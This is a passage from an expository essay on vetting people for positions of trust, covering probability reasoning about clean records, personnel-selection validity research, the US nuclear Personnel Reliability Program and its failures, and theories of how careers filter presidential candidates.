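Suppose 5 percent of candidates are untrustworthy, and each lesser test has a 2 percent chance of exposing such a candidate. Trustworthy candidates always pass, and the result of one test does not affect the next. Among 1,000 candidates, 50 are untrustworthy. Each of them has a 98 percent chance of passing one test and about a 36.4 percent chance (0.98^50) of passing fifty. So about 18 of the 50 still have clean records, alongside all 950 trustworthy candidates. A candidate with a clean record therefore has an 18 in 968 chance, or about 1.9 percent, of being untrustworthy.

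In general, if a share *p* of candidates is untrustworthy and each test exposes them with probability *d*, the chance that someone with *n* clean tests is untrustworthy is

*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ / [*p*(1 − *d*)ⁿ + (1 − *p*)]

The result depends heavily on *d*:

| Chance that one test exposes an untrustworthy candidate | Untrustworthy candidates, out of 50, still clean after 50 tests | Chance that a candidate with a clean record is untrustworthy |
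|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18.2 | 1.9% |
| 0.1% | 47.6 | 4.8% |
| 0 (perfect concealment) | 50 | 5% |

The records in all three rows look identical, with fifty tests and no failures. Passing fifty tests that each have a 2 percent chance of exposing an untrustworthy candidate is as reassuring as passing about 1,010 tests with a 0.1 percent chance, or a single test with a 64 percent chance. The number of tests therefore matters much less than whether an untrustworthy candidate would act differently in them from a trustworthy one. A shopkeeper who counts the till every night could employ a dishonest clerk for thirty years without finding out, because the clerk would expect to be caught. Candidates who know what their judge hopes to see can also push the chance of exposure towards zero.

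Trustworthy people also fail some tests, which makes a clean record on those tests even weaker evidence of trustworthiness. If honest and dishonest officials are equally likely to misfile a document, a spotless filing record is no evidence of honesty, however hard it is to achieve.

The calculation also assumes that all untrustworthy candidates are equally likely to slip. Suppose instead that half of them are careless, with a 4 percent chance of exposure in each test, and half never slip. Their average chance of exposure is still 2 percent at the start. But after fifty clean tests, the chance that a candidate is untrustworthy is 2.9 percent, and further tests can never bring it below about 2.6 percent. Long careers expose most of the careless, so the untrustworthy people who remain at the top are mostly the careful ones.

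These probabilities are invented, and real examiners don't know the actual values. But for each item in a file, they can at least ask what a dishonest person would have done in the same position. A clean record from years of handling unaudited cash is some evidence of honesty, because a thief would probably have taken some of it.

### No failures so far

If *n* trials produce no failures, the statistical "rule of three" puts the failure rate below about 3/*n* with 95 percent confidence. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. A higher rate would make a clean record even less likely. After fifty clean tests, the failure rate could still be as high as 6 percent.

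Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that nobody has yet seen. The guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples of more than thirty, and advises asking how thoroughly anyone looked for the harm and how long they followed the patients. Both questions apply to officials. In some of the trials with no recorded failure, the official may have failed without anyone noticing.

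Even with perfect detection, a clean record sets only a loose upper limit on the rate of a rare act. An intelligence officer who has worked for twelve years has about 3,000 clean working days. By the rule of three, we can be 95% confident that the officer's rate of betrayal is below one in 1,000 working days, or about one every four years, which would not reassure any agency. Officials who trust such an officer are relying mostly on the rarity of betrayal among officers, and only a little on the officer's own record.

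The rule also applies only if future trials resemble past ones. A drug that harms only people with kidney disease will look safe in a trial that excluded them, whether the trial had 300 patients or 30,000. Promotion changes the conditions in a similar way. A deputy's days under a watchful superior are not a sample of that person's days in charge, so the rule sets no limit on the chance of betrayal on those later days.

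### Why the rejected leave no record

Researchers could replace invented probabilities with real ones by comparing what examiners thought of people with how those people later behaved. But the examiners' decisions distort the comparison because they determine who can be studied. Suppose an agency refuses every applicant who owes more than $20,000. Years later, a researcher compares its employees' debts at entry with their security records and finds almost no connection. Heavy debt may still be an excellent warning sign, but the researcher can't tell because the agency hired nobody with heavy debts.

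This distortion is called range restriction. If applicants receive scores, statisticians can try to correct for it by measuring how much narrower the spread of scores is among those hired than among all applicants. When an employer hires the better-scoring half, the spread among those hired is about 60 percent of the original, and the standard formula can raise the observed correlation by as much as two-thirds. The correction assumes that the same pattern would have held among the people rejected, whose performance in the job nobody observes. If the only result is pass or fail, everyone hired has passed, so there is no correlation to correct.

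Psychologists who study hiring have the largest body of evidence on such predictions, but they had overcorrected their estimates. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* that selection methods are still useful but predict performance considerably less well than the field had believed.

The mistake came from mixing two kinds of study. In some, researchers test applicants, the employer hires partly on the scores, and the researchers measure performance later. Hiring this way can severely restrict the range of scores. In about 80 percent of studies, though, researchers test people who already have the job and were chosen in some other way, so the range has hardly narrowed. Earlier reviewers applied corrections from the applicant studies to both kinds. For structured interviews, in which every candidate answers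 the same planned questions, the average observed correlation in one major review was 0.28. Correcting for unreliable performance ratings raised it to 0.37, and correcting for range restriction raised it to 0.51. Sackett and colleagues dropped that last correction, combined the result with newer studies, and arrived at 0.42.

| Method | Predictive validity, 1998 estimate | Predictive validity, 2022 estimate |
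|---|---|---|
| Structured interviews | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Unstructured interviews | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Integrity tests | 0.41 | 0.31 |

In a 2023 follow-up, *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, the same researchers lowered the figure for ability tests again, to 0.23. Oh and colleagues objected that year to several of their methodological choices. Sackett's team replied in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis* that they favour correction whenever a researcher has the information to do it properly.

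Integrity tests are the closest of these methods to vetting, since they are meant to measure honesty and dependability. Their validity estimate is also the least certain. It averages two large reviews, which found validities of 0.44 and 0.18, and Sackett and colleagues report that an earlier attempt to explain the difference failed. Validity also varies so much between workplaces that it would be below 0.05 in about one setting in ten.

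Even a firm figure would be for the wrong outcome, because these studies, including those of integrity tests, measure overall job performance, usually through supervisors' ratings. Every employee performs well or badly to some degree, and a supervisor is there to notice. Abuse of power is rare and hidden, and it often becomes possible only when there is no supervisor. The studies therefore provide almost no evidence about whether a manager with excellent ratings would abuse an unsupervised post.

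We also can't carry the numbers over, because correlations shrink when the outcome is rare. The strict polygraph test in the council's example catches 80 percent of spies, but its predictive validity among the 10,000 employees is only about 0.06. In a group where one person in ten was a spy, the same test would have a validity of about 0.46.

The revised ranking is also discouraging for anyone choosing a leader. The methods near the top, such as structured interviews, job knowledge tests and work samples, are mostly specific to the job, while general measures of ability and personality tend to do worse. An employer can ask a welder to weld something before hiring them, but nobody can safely give a candidate supreme power to see how they use it.

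### Screening only where the risk is highest

The Defense Department's PERSEREC centre met several of these problems when officials asked whether psychologically screening all applicants could prevent insider attacks. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening to Prevent Insider Attacks*, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) reviewed the unclassified research and interviewed nine experts. They accepted that personality matters. Narcissism, for example, appears repeatedly in case studies of insiders who harmed their employers. But they advised against screening every applicant.

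One of their reasons was that insider attacks are rare while narcissism and introversion are common, so a department that treated such traits as warning signs would accuse many harmless people. The researchers also found no single accepted profile of an attacker, and could not say how much of a trait should cause concern.

The researchers also warned that applicants may misrepresent themselves. According to research they cite, 24 to 50 percent of job applicants deliberately distort their answers. Someone who joins in order to do harm has the most reason to distort their answers, and websites offer coaching. Some questionnaires contain validity scales, which are sets of items designed to reveal implausible patterns of answers. The researchers recommended that any screening programme include tests with these scales as one part of a broader assessment. Alternatively, a clinician can interview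 and score the applicant, which takes at least three hours per person.

Baweja and colleagues recommended first testing the people whose positions carry the highest risk, such as those with seniority or access to sensitive information, and using the results to pick a smaller group for fuller evaluation. They also wanted the department to retest employees when a colleague or supervisor reported a concern, since a person's risk changes over time.

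These proposals help for different reasons. Senior people are not obviously more likely than junior ones to betray their employer, so screening them may produce just as many false alarms for each real threat. Screening them is worthwhile because missing a disloyal senior official does more harm. Testing people after a report raises the base rate, provided the reports have some substance. If one in ten people reported by colleagues were spies, about 36 percent of those who failed the strict polygraph would be spies, compared with 0.5 percent when the agency tests everyone.

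Because insider attacks are rare, the researchers also suggested checking whether the tests predict more common kinds of workplace misconduct, and measuring how often such misconduct occurs before and after the department expands screening. Such a study is feasible and would show whether the tests predict anything in this population, though not whether they predict espionage.

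## Reliability: certifying and watching nuclear weapons personnel

The United States military has screened and watched the people who work with its nuclear weapons since about 1960. Its Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) covers bomber pilots, missile crews, submariners, guards, mechanics and the people who handle launch codes. All of them need a security clearance, and a commander who knows them must also certify them as reliable. The commander can take them off nuclear work at once if they start drinking heavily, fall ill or act strangely.

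### Certifying people without a test

In 1957 and 1958 an Air Force committee of psychologists, psychiatrists and accident specialists considered how to stop human failings from causing a nuclear disaster. The Stanford physician Herbert Abrams reports in *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons* (1986) that the committee concluded good screening might make an unauthorised launch less likely but could not make every act involving a weapon safe. In 1958 Fred Iklé and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, recommended that the military both screen its personnel and put coded locks on the weapons. The military did both within a few years. President Kennedy ordered locks for American weapons in Europe in June 1962, at about the time the services were setting up their reliability programs.

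An Army training text for soldiers who move nuclear weapons says that human unpredictability "precludes any positive test of reliability", so officers may presume that someone is reliable until they have evidence otherwise. Because they have no test, they must screen people beforehand and keep evaluating them afterwards.

Under the Department of the Army's *Nuclear Surety* (2000), a regulation on nuclear safety and security, only people who have "demonstrated the highest degree of individual reliability" may do nuclear work. This standard sounds more demanding than the screening can be, because the officer who decides must rely on files, medical advice and an interview. Someone who has never had charge of a nuclear weapon cannot have demonstrated reliability with one, and a good file mostly shows an absence of trouble.

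### From certification to removal

The current rules are in the Department of Defense manual *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), last amended in 2022. Commanders first classify jobs by what their holders could do. A job is "critical" if its holder could tamper with a weapon unnoticed, could help launch one, or controls the codes and orders for using one. Submarine commanders, bomber pilots and missile crews hold critical positions. A job is "controlled" if its holder guards a weapon, or can reach one but lacks the technical knowledge to misuse it. Armed sentries and crane operators hold controlled positions. Cooks and clerks in the same unit need no certification. People in critical positions must be eligible for Top Secret information, and those in controlled positions for Secret.

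A certifying official then decides whether a candidate may fill the job. The official is normally the commander or another superior who sees the person often enough to keep judging them. The official starts from the background investigation for the clearance, which should be no more than five years old, and reads the candidate's personnel file. Medical staff review the candidate's health records, including any on mental health, and report anything that might affect reliability. If the records are inadequate, the medical staff evaluate the candidate themselves. The official must also interview the candidate in person, separately from the routine briefing for new arrivals. Everyone in the program is subject to drug testing, and people in some command-and-control jobs are also subject to random polygraph examinations.

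The certifying official looks for someone who is dependable, alert, technically competent, able to adapt in an emergency, emotionally stable, honest and loyal, and who has a positive attitude toward nuclear duty. The conduct that counts against a candidate largely matches the adjudicative guidelines for clearances. The differences, according to ClearanceJobs' *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP) Explained* (2025), are that the PRP has no separate headings for allegiance, foreign influence, foreign preference, sexual behaviour or outside activities, and adds one for sexual harassment and assault. Clearance officials have presumably dealt with loyalty already, so the certifying official mainly judges whether the person is steady.

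Certifying officials must reject anyone who has trafficked in drugs, has ever taken a drug that can cause flashbacks, or has a severe substance use disorder. They must also reject anyone who fails treatment for an alcohol problem or loses a clearance. If they lose confidence in a person, they must reject that person even if no other ground applies.

The official can grant interim certification before the background investigation is finished. The guards' entry lists mark people with interim certification, and two of them may not work together as a pair. This ensures that at least one person in each pair has a completed investigation.

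Once certified, people must report anything about themselves or their colleagues that might affect reliability. They agree to let officials check their medical, police, employment and credit records. Medical staff tell the certifying official when an illness, prescription or period of stress might impair someone's work. If a person has not been observed for a while, as is often the case with reservists, the official has to gather the missing information, for instance through another interview, a credit check or a call to a civilian employer.

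Abrams quotes Christy and Rasmussen's 1963 observation that the most dangerous situations in the Navy had involved people who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they were first assigned to sensitive duties. Better screening could not have helped much if there was nothing yet to find, so there is good reason to keep watching people after they are assigned.

A certifying official who is worried about someone can suspend them for up to three months, and can extend this in stages to a year. Suspension takes the person off nuclear work without starting a case against them. Suspected suicidal behaviour always leads to suspension until mental health staff have assessed the person. Decertification is more serious and goes on the person's permanent record. The certifying official has fifteen working days to give written reasons, and a more senior reviewing official must approve the decision.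 According to ClearanceJobs, the Army and Navy let people submit a written rebuttal, and the Navy also lets them appeal against the reviewing official's decision. The Air Force only lets them ask a higher authority to reconsider.

Someone who has lost certification can regain it if the reason no longer applies and the head of the service or agency agrees. After an alcohol use disorder, this requires intensive treatment, a year of strict aftercare and a favourable psychological evaluation. The person then repeats the whole initial screening.

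The Department of Energy, which is responsible for building and maintaining the warheads, runs a similar program for its own workforce. This is the program that refused Ronnie Foote. The department's 2004 rule, *Human Reliability Program*, merged two older programs and brought together reviews by supervisors, doctors, managers and security specialists. According to the department's *What Is the HRP?*, officials test every candidate for alcohol and illegal drugs, then test certified people for drugs without warning at least once every twelve months.

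### Sixteen years of removals

Clearance officials have trouble even counting the people they reject, but the Pentagon recorded how many people it removed from nuclear duty and why. Abrams (1991), in *Human Reliability and Safety in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, gives the totals for 1975 to 1990, from which these years come:

| Year | People in the PRP | Decertified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
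| 1975 | 119,625 | 5,128 | 4.3% |
| 1978 | 116,253 | 5,797 | 5.0% |
| 1983 | 104,772 | 5,085 | 4.9% |
| 1986 | 97,693 | 2,531 | 2.6% |
| 1990 | 66,510 | 1,900 | 2.9% |

Over the sixteen years commanders removed about 66,000 people, for these reasons:

| Reason | Decertified, 1975–1990 |
|---|---|
| Drug abuse | 19,863 |
| Mental, physical or character traits | 13,413 |
| Court martial, serious convictions or contempt for authority | 10,660 |
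| Poor attitude or motivation | 10,132 |
| Alcohol abuse | 6,919 |
| Negligence | 5,146 |

Comparable figures for later years are hard to find. The services must still send the Pentagon a report on certifications and removals every February, but they do not seem to publish it.

Commanders removed 1,900 people from nuclear duty over the whole of the last year, and the number on duty at any one time depended on how long each stayed before being removed. Abrams's inference that at least 1,900 unstable people were on duty at once therefore doesn't follow from the total. If removal took a month on average, about 160 of them were on duty on a typical day. If it took a year, the number was 1,900, and if it took two years, 3,800. Some of them were not unstable in any ordinary sense, since commanders also removed people for negligence or a poor attitude. But the total leaves out everyone whom commanders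 never caught, so the true number could have been higher or lower than Abrams's.

Drug use gives a rough idea of how many people commanders missed. In a 1980 Pentagon survey of more than 15,000 randomly chosen service members, 27 percent said they had used drugs in the past thirty days. From 1975 to 1984, commanders removed about 1,700 people a year from the PRP for drug abuse, or 1.5 percent of those in it. People in the PRP had passed extra screening and probably used drugs less than their colleagues. But even if they were only a quarter as likely to use drugs, nearly 7 percent would have done so in a given month, more than four times the share that commanders removed for drug abuse in a year.

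Abrams calculated that if people typically spent four years in the program, about 18 percent would eventually lose their certification. He took this as a sign that screening was imperfect, which it certainly was, but a removal shows that screening failed only if the problem existed when the person entered. A sailor who begins drinking after a divorce in his third year was a sound choice at the start, and the program is meant to take him off duty. The published totals don't show when people were removed, which would help to separate problems that screeners missed from those that developed later. Many removals in the first few months would suggest that screeners had overlooked something, while an even spread over several years would suggest that most problems arose after entry.

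We also can't treat a falling removal rate as a sign of a healthier force. Fewer removals could result from better recruits, fewer temptations or less attentive commanders. Abrams plausibly attributes most of the fall in the 1980s to the drug tests and "zero tolerance" policy that the military introduced in 1981. Nearly 40 percent of service members aged 18 to 25 reported recent drug use in 1980, compared with about 14 percent in 1985. Removals for alcohol rose, although surveys found that alcohol dependence in the military had stayed about the same and average consumption had fallen. The most likely explanation is that commanders became less tolerant of drinkers.

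### What colleagues knew

A commander can't watch a submarine crew at home or in the bunkroom, so the program depends on colleagues to speak up. In 1989 and 1990, a series of deaths connected with the Bangor submarine base in Washington State showed how easily this could fail. The base had 1,024 certified people and about 1,700 nuclear weapons.

In January 1989 Patrick Jelly, an 18-year-old Marine guarding the base's weapons facility, shot himself in a watchtower. For several weeks he had talked about suicide, stuck a threaded needle into his arms, and told people he was the reincarnation of a dead Vietnam soldier. Nobody reported him, though Abrams thinks a report of any of this would have led to the loss of his certification.

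A year later, according to the official account, Shyam Drizpaul, a fire-control technician on the submarine *Michigan*, killed two fellow crew members, then a pawnshop clerk, and finally himself. A lawyer for his family disputed this and argued that Drizpaul was murdered too. Drizpaul was one of the people who would carry out an order to launch the submarine's missiles. Navy investigators found that people around him had known that he drank heavily, carried an unregistered handgun and claimed to be a trained assassin, but none of this had reached his superiors.

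We can learn less from the other two cases, because Abrams does not mention any warning that colleagues missed in either. In July 1989 a fire-control technician from another Bangor submarine murdered an elderly couple who had placed an advertisement. The Navy reviewed his records and reportedly found no fault with the screening. In August police arrested a former commander of a submarine group at Bangor after he stabbed two people to death, but by then he was running a reserve unit in Portland. Abrams chose Bangor because of these crimes, so we cannot use them to estimate how common such people were in the nuclear forces.

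Some colleagues keep quiet out of friendship, and some because they don't want to be known as informers. Commanders also have a reason to keep quiet, since a specialist may be hard to replace. In 1969 an Air Force major kept three men guarding nuclear weapons after learning that they had dangerous psychiatric problems, and testified that he had been short of staff. An Army company commander at a missile site later ignored a subordinate's request for drug checks for three months, knowing he was unlikely to get replacements for anyone he lost. In another Army missile battalion, 23 members of the PRP stayed on after drug dealers in the unit identified them as users, because officials lacked the hard evidence to deny them clearances.

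Missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana also protected one another. In January 2014, investigators looking into drug use found that officers had been texting each other the answers to a monthly proficiency test. By the end of the month the Air Force had implicated 92 of them, almost half of the base's launch officers. Air Force Secretary Deborah Lee James said that some had cheated and others had known about it and kept quiet. The pass mark was 90 percent, but commanders used the scores to decide promotions, and officers believed they needed 100.

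Cheating on a test is very different from misusing a missile, and the pressure to score 100 explains much of the cheating. The officers' failure to report each other is more worrying. They held critical positions and had a duty to report, yet the Air Force learned of the cheating only because it was investigating something else.

The Air Force removed nine officers from command at Malmstrom, the head of the missile wing resigned, and the monthly tests became pass or fail. The change to the tests probably did the most to encourage honesty, because an officer who could reach the pass mark no longer gained anything by cheating. Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel ordered two wider reviews of the nuclear forces, and the reviewers' many complaints included how burdensome the PRP had become. In its January 2015 manual, the Department of Defense called the PRP "the commander's program" and forbade the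 services to add requirements of their own. The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program (PRP)* (2024) was also meant to simplify the process and help certifying officials decide more efficiently, though it requires uniformed members of the program to take a drug test every calendar year.

Simpler rules should give commanders more time to get to know their people. But they also give more discretion to officers who will be short a crew member if they judge someone unfit, the same conflict the major faced in 1969.

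Drug testing does not depend on colleagues reporting one another, but it detects only the drugs that the laboratory looks for. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that the Air Force had disciplined fourteen airmen over drug offences in 2015 and 2016. They belonged to the force that guards the nuclear missiles at F.E. Warren, a base in Wyoming, and several had taken LSD. The military had dropped LSD from its standard drug test about a decade earlier because so few people tested positive. Investigators discovered the group after one airman posted a video of himself smoking marijuana. The Air Force did not accuse any of them of taking drugs on duty, and the PRP may not have covered them all, since the services can hold guards to separate standards. But the PRP excludes anyone who has ever used LSD, because it can cause flashbacks, and the standard test could not have detected someone breaking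 that rule.

### Hiding an illness to keep a job

People in the PRP must also report their own problems, which gives them a reason to avoid the doctor. A missile officer who seeks help for depression may lose nuclear duty for months, and colleagues will notice, while an officer who tells nobody stays on the crew. A strict rule about illness can therefore make a force look healthier on paper while more of its members go untreated.

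It is hard to measure how often nuclear weapons personnel hide an illness, because those who succeed do not appear in the records. Airline and private pilots, who must also satisfy a medical examiner to keep flying, offer a comparison. In a 2022 survey of 3,765 pilots, William Hoffman and colleagues found that 56 percent had at some point avoided health care because they feared losing their medical certificate. Pilots with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to respond, and some of those who avoided care surely had nothing serious. Even so, the result suggests that concealment is common when people could lose their work by seeking treatment.

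The Department of Defense has tried to reduce this incentive to stay silent. A commander can suspend someone during treatment without decertifying them, and can certify a person whose past mental illness is under control. Medical staff report a diagnosis that affects reliability but do not reveal the private event behind it. A victim of sexual assault who wants to keep the assault confidential can tell a medical officer, who can have the victim suspended from nuclear duty without revealing why. These rules make asking for help less risky, but someone who expects the diagnosis itself to end their career still has reason to say nothing.

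The best-known failure to follow up signs of mental illness happened outside the nuclear forces and involved Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax vaccines at an Army laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The FBI held him responsible for the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

A federal judge allowed a panel of psychiatrists and other experts to study his sealed medical records. In a 2011 report, they concluded that his psychiatric history should have kept him from getting a clearance and working with anthrax. By their account, he had hinted at psychological symptoms on an Army health form in the 1980s, and nobody pursued it. In 2000 he told a counsellor about a plan to poison someone.

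The panel accepted the FBI's view that Ivins was guilty, so its members read his record with that outcome in mind, as Tacitus did when he wrote about Galba. They also had therapists' notes that his supervisors had never seen. Their findings therefore don't show that an ordinary examiner could have predicted the letters in 1980, when Ivins joined the laboratory. The criticism of the health form is more convincing, because it holds even if Ivins was innocent. The Army didn't question a scientist working with anthrax after he had given it a reason to. It had no reliability program for work with dangerous germs at the time of the attacks, and later created one modelled on the PRP.

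### Who deserves credit for the launches that never happened

Defenders of the PRP can point out that, as far as the public knows, no certified person has launched or set off a nuclear weapon without authority in more than sixty years, though the program covered well over 100,000 people at its height. The program exists mainly to prevent such an event, but it has had other failures. John Walker, who led a spy ring that sold Navy secrets to the Soviet Union from 1968, was a certified member. In August 2007, airmen in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, and nobody noticed for about a day and a half that they were missing.

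After 66 years without such an event, the rule of three gives 95 percent confidence that the rate is below about one every 22 years. That limit is far too loose to be comforting. Anyone who believes the risk is much lower is relying on what they know about the precautions, and vetting is only one of these.

Under the two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon or able to complete a critical act alone, and each person must know enough about the work to recognise when the other is doing something wrong. To illustrate the rule's effect with invented numbers, suppose 4 in every 10,000 unscreened people would set off a weapon if they could, and vetting reduces this to 1 in 10,000. The military needs 100,000 people, who work either alone or in 50,000 random pairs, and a pair is dangerous only if both members are.

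| | Without vetting | With vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous people, if everyone works alone | 40 | 10 |
| Dangerous pairs, if everyone works in pairs | 0.008 | 0.0005 |

In this example, vetting removes three-quarters of the dangerous people and makes a dangerous pair sixteen times less likely. But because everyone works in pairs, we would expect no unauthorised launch whether or not the military vetted anyone. So although vetting works well here, the clean record is almost no evidence that it does.

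We also cannot say how much of the safety is due to each precaution. If two people act independently, the risk from the pair is one person's risk multiplied by the other's, so the value of vetting depends on whether people work in pairs, and the value of pairing depends on how well the military has vetted them. But the two may not be independent. Friends may share a grievance, one may bully or deceive the other, and the officers at Malmstrom broke rules together. Pairing protects less, and vetting matters more, if dangerous people tend to find each other.

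A coded lock, or permissive action link, adds a barrier that does not depend on anyone's character. The weapon will not arm until someone enters a code that the crew does not have, so even two dangerous people with access to a bomb could not set it off as intended. Land-based missiles have further protection. In the system that Abrams described in 1991, four officers in two separate launch centres had to agree to fire even after an authorisation code arrived, and any other launch centre could send a command to stop them.

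A comparison of weapons with and without these precautions might show how much vetting contributes. The military introduced reliability programs and coded locks at about the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects in the early years. Submarines are more useful because their missiles still had no coded locks in 1991, and a determined crew could have launched them without permission. The Navy claimed that at least thirty people would have had to cooperate, though critics thought the number was smaller. Decades of patrols without an unauthorised launch are therefore better evidence about people than the record of locked weapons. But they could be stronger evidence that most sailors are sane, and that a group of thirty would not agree to start a war, than that the Navy is good at selecting them.

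Britain's record makes it even harder to credit the PRP with preventing unauthorised launches. According to Abrams, the British had no coded locks in 1991 and did not screen nuclear personnel beyond the normal checks for military service. They too have had no known unauthorised launch. Britain's arsenal was far smaller and fewer people handled it, so we would expect fewer incidents there. The comparison shows that a country could have the same clean record without American screening, though not that the screening was useless.

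Vetting matters more when the physical barriers to using nuclear weapons are removed. Abrams expected commanders to hand out release codes early in a crisis to avoid delay, especially for short-range weapons. Certification may lapse at the same time, since the Department of the Army conceded in 2000 that units might be unable to follow PRP procedures in the transition to war. The crews would then be exhausted and frightened, and people nobody had screened might have joined them. They would be awaiting orders from a president, whom no certifying official ever examines.

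## Filtering: what a career in lower office shows about a head of state

A missile officer may not hold a launch key until a commander has certified him as reliable. The president who can order him to turn the key must be at least thirty-five, a natural-born citizen and a resident of the country for fourteen years. Presidents need no security clearance, because access to secrets comes with the office. No law requires them to see a psychiatrist, and they are exempt from the two-person rule. Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011) reports that Dick Cheney, as vice president, told Fox News that a president could launch a devastating attack without checking with anybody.

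In 1973 Major Harold Hering of the US Air Force, who was training to launch Minuteman missiles, asked his instructor how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. He had assumed that "some sort of checks and balances" kept one man from ordering a launch on a whim, he says in Bunk's *What if the President Ordering a Nuclear Attack isn't Sane?*. The Air Force removed him from the course. Hering told a board of inquiry that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, so he had to be able to recognise one. The Air Force replied that this was beyond his "need to know". After two years of appeals, he had to leave the service.

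The Slate article, whose writer admired Hering enough to dedicate a book to him, gives less room to the Air Force's side. The Air Force had a reasonable case. A missile officer in a bunker knows much less about the president's state of mind than the people around the president do. If crews stopped to consider it, an enemy might hope that they would never fire. The military needs crews who will not launch without an order and who will launch when they get one, and Hering had raised doubts about whether he would obey an order to launch. He later said that he was perhaps not a good match for the job. But the more dependably crews obey, the more everyone's safety depends on the person giving the order, so the Air Force's reason for removing Hering is also a reason to take his question seriously.

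Richard Nixon was drinking heavily as the Watergate scandal worsened, and his defense secretary, James Schlesinger, reportedly told officials to check with Schlesinger before acting on any unusual order from the president. If the report is true, the main safeguard against an unfit president in those months was a cabinet member's private instruction, which had no clear basis in law.

### Leaving the judgment to voters

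The usual defence of the president's exemption is that a psychiatrist or general who could disqualify a candidate could overrule the electorate, and would need vetting too. A government could also use such an examination against its opponents, as Soviet officials did when they had dissidents declared mentally ill. Voters have to live with the result of their choice and can reverse it four years later.

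The framers of the Constitution had a small body of electors choose the president, and Alexander Hamilton explained why in the sixty-eighth *Federalist* essay (1788). Citizens would pick electors for their knowledge and judgment, and the electors would investigate the candidates' qualities. They would meet separately in each state, which would make them harder to bribe or stir up, and nobody holding federal office could be an elector. Hamilton thought a man might win a single state through "low intrigue, and the little arts of popularity", but would need better qualities to win the whole country. He believed this process gave "a moral certainty" that only someone with the necessary qualifications would become president.

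Hamilton expected electors to examine the candidates, but within a few elections political parties had most electors promising their votes in advance. In *Chiafalo v. Washington* (2020), the Supreme Court held that a state may punish electors who break such a promise. An elector who discovered something alarming about a candidate in December might now be fined for acting on it.

Voters are not well placed to do this vetting instead. Jacquart and Antonakis, in *When does charisma matter for top-level leaders?*, studied American presidential elections and ran an experiment in which people decided whether to keep a company's chief executive. They found that people judge leaders by results when these are clearly good or bad, but that charisma matters more when results are ambiguous. Much of charisma is a way of speaking that uses vivid metaphors, stories and moral conviction. Results are also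 a poor guide if the leader did not cause them. In one study they cite, the pay of American oil executives rose with profits that depended on the world oil price.

A voter who judges an incumbent by the economy is at least judging a record in the same office. A newcomer has no such record, and speaking ability is a very poor guide to how someone will treat subordinates who cannot refuse an order. The colleagues, party officials and local voters who watched the candidate in lesser posts therefore have to do most of the useful vetting earlier.

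### How a long career makes candidates alike

Gautam Mukunda's 2011 doctoral thesis in political science, *The paths of glory*, sets out Leader Filtration Theory, which explains what this earlier examination does. Organisations usually choose leaders from people they have evaluated for years, and at each promotion they drop those who seem unsuitable. Candidates also adjust to what their evaluators want, as Mukunda told Koch in a 2012 interview, *The making of a stellar president*. By the end, the remaining candidates are so alike that it hardly matters which of them wins. Mukunda calls leaders chosen this way "filtered".

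An unfiltered leader has bypassed the process. A general may become president because of a war record, a vice president may inherit the office after a death, or a party may nominate somebody with a famous name and a short career. Nobody has had much chance to screen out such a person's unusual traits, good or bad. In the theory's second stage, the new leader meets resistance from colleagues, legislators and circumstances. If the resistance is weak, an unfiltered leader will do things that no other plausible candidate would have done.

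Mukunda measures a leader's impact by comparison with the person most likely to have held the job otherwise, so an excellent leader can have little impact. Big Think's *Measuring Lincoln* gives the example of Jack Welch, a celebrated head of General Electric. The company was so good at developing managers that whoever it had picked instead of Welch would probably have done well too.

In the thesis, Mukunda argues that Thomas Jefferson, a filtered president, handled the Louisiana Purchase much as his rivals would have, whereas Abraham Lincoln made decisions that no alternative president would have made. He finds the same contrast between two British prime ministers, the filtered Neville Chamberlain and the unfiltered Winston Churchill. Churchill is a surprising example, since by 1940 he had been in Parliament for most of four decades and had held several of the highest offices. But his colleagues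 had evaluated him at length and kept him out of government for most of the 1930s, and he became prime minister because the war had discredited the leaders who had passed the filter.

The theory predicts only that unfiltered leaders will vary more in performance, not that they will be worse on average. Suppose filtered presidents score between 40 and 60 on some scale of performance and unfiltered ones between 0 and 100, with every score in each range equally likely. Both groups average 50, but one unfiltered president in five will score below 20, and no filtered president will. A country content with a 50 should choose the filtered candidate, while a country facing ruin might sensibly gamble on an unfiltered one who could score 90.

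Mukunda recounts in *Picking Presidents* that the Republican Party made Theodore Roosevelt vice president to get him out of New York. Mark Hanna, the party's most powerful organiser, warned that only one life stood between "this madman" and the presidency. An assassin killed President McKinley in 1901, and Roosevelt became one of the presidents historians most admire. Hanna was right that Roosevelt would not behave like other Republicans, but wrong to think this would make him a bad president.

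### Counting the best and worst presidents

To test the theory, Mukunda combined historians' rankings of the presidents into one list and classified each president as filtered or unfiltered. Whitford and Elkind (2012) give the results in *Does experience really count for leaders?*, a review of his book *Indispensable*. Seven of the ten best presidents were unfiltered: Lincoln, Franklin Roosevelt, Washington, Theodore Roosevelt, Wilson, Eisenhower and Polk. Eight of the ten worst were also unfiltered: Harding, Pierce, Andrew Johnson, George W. Bush, Grant, Fillmore, Tyler and Coolidge.

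Mukunda told Koch that the United States picks such leaders about half the time. If we take a round figure of 40 presidents, half of them unfiltered, the groups divide like this:

| | Ten best | Middle twenty | Ten worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Filtered | 3 | 15 | 2 |

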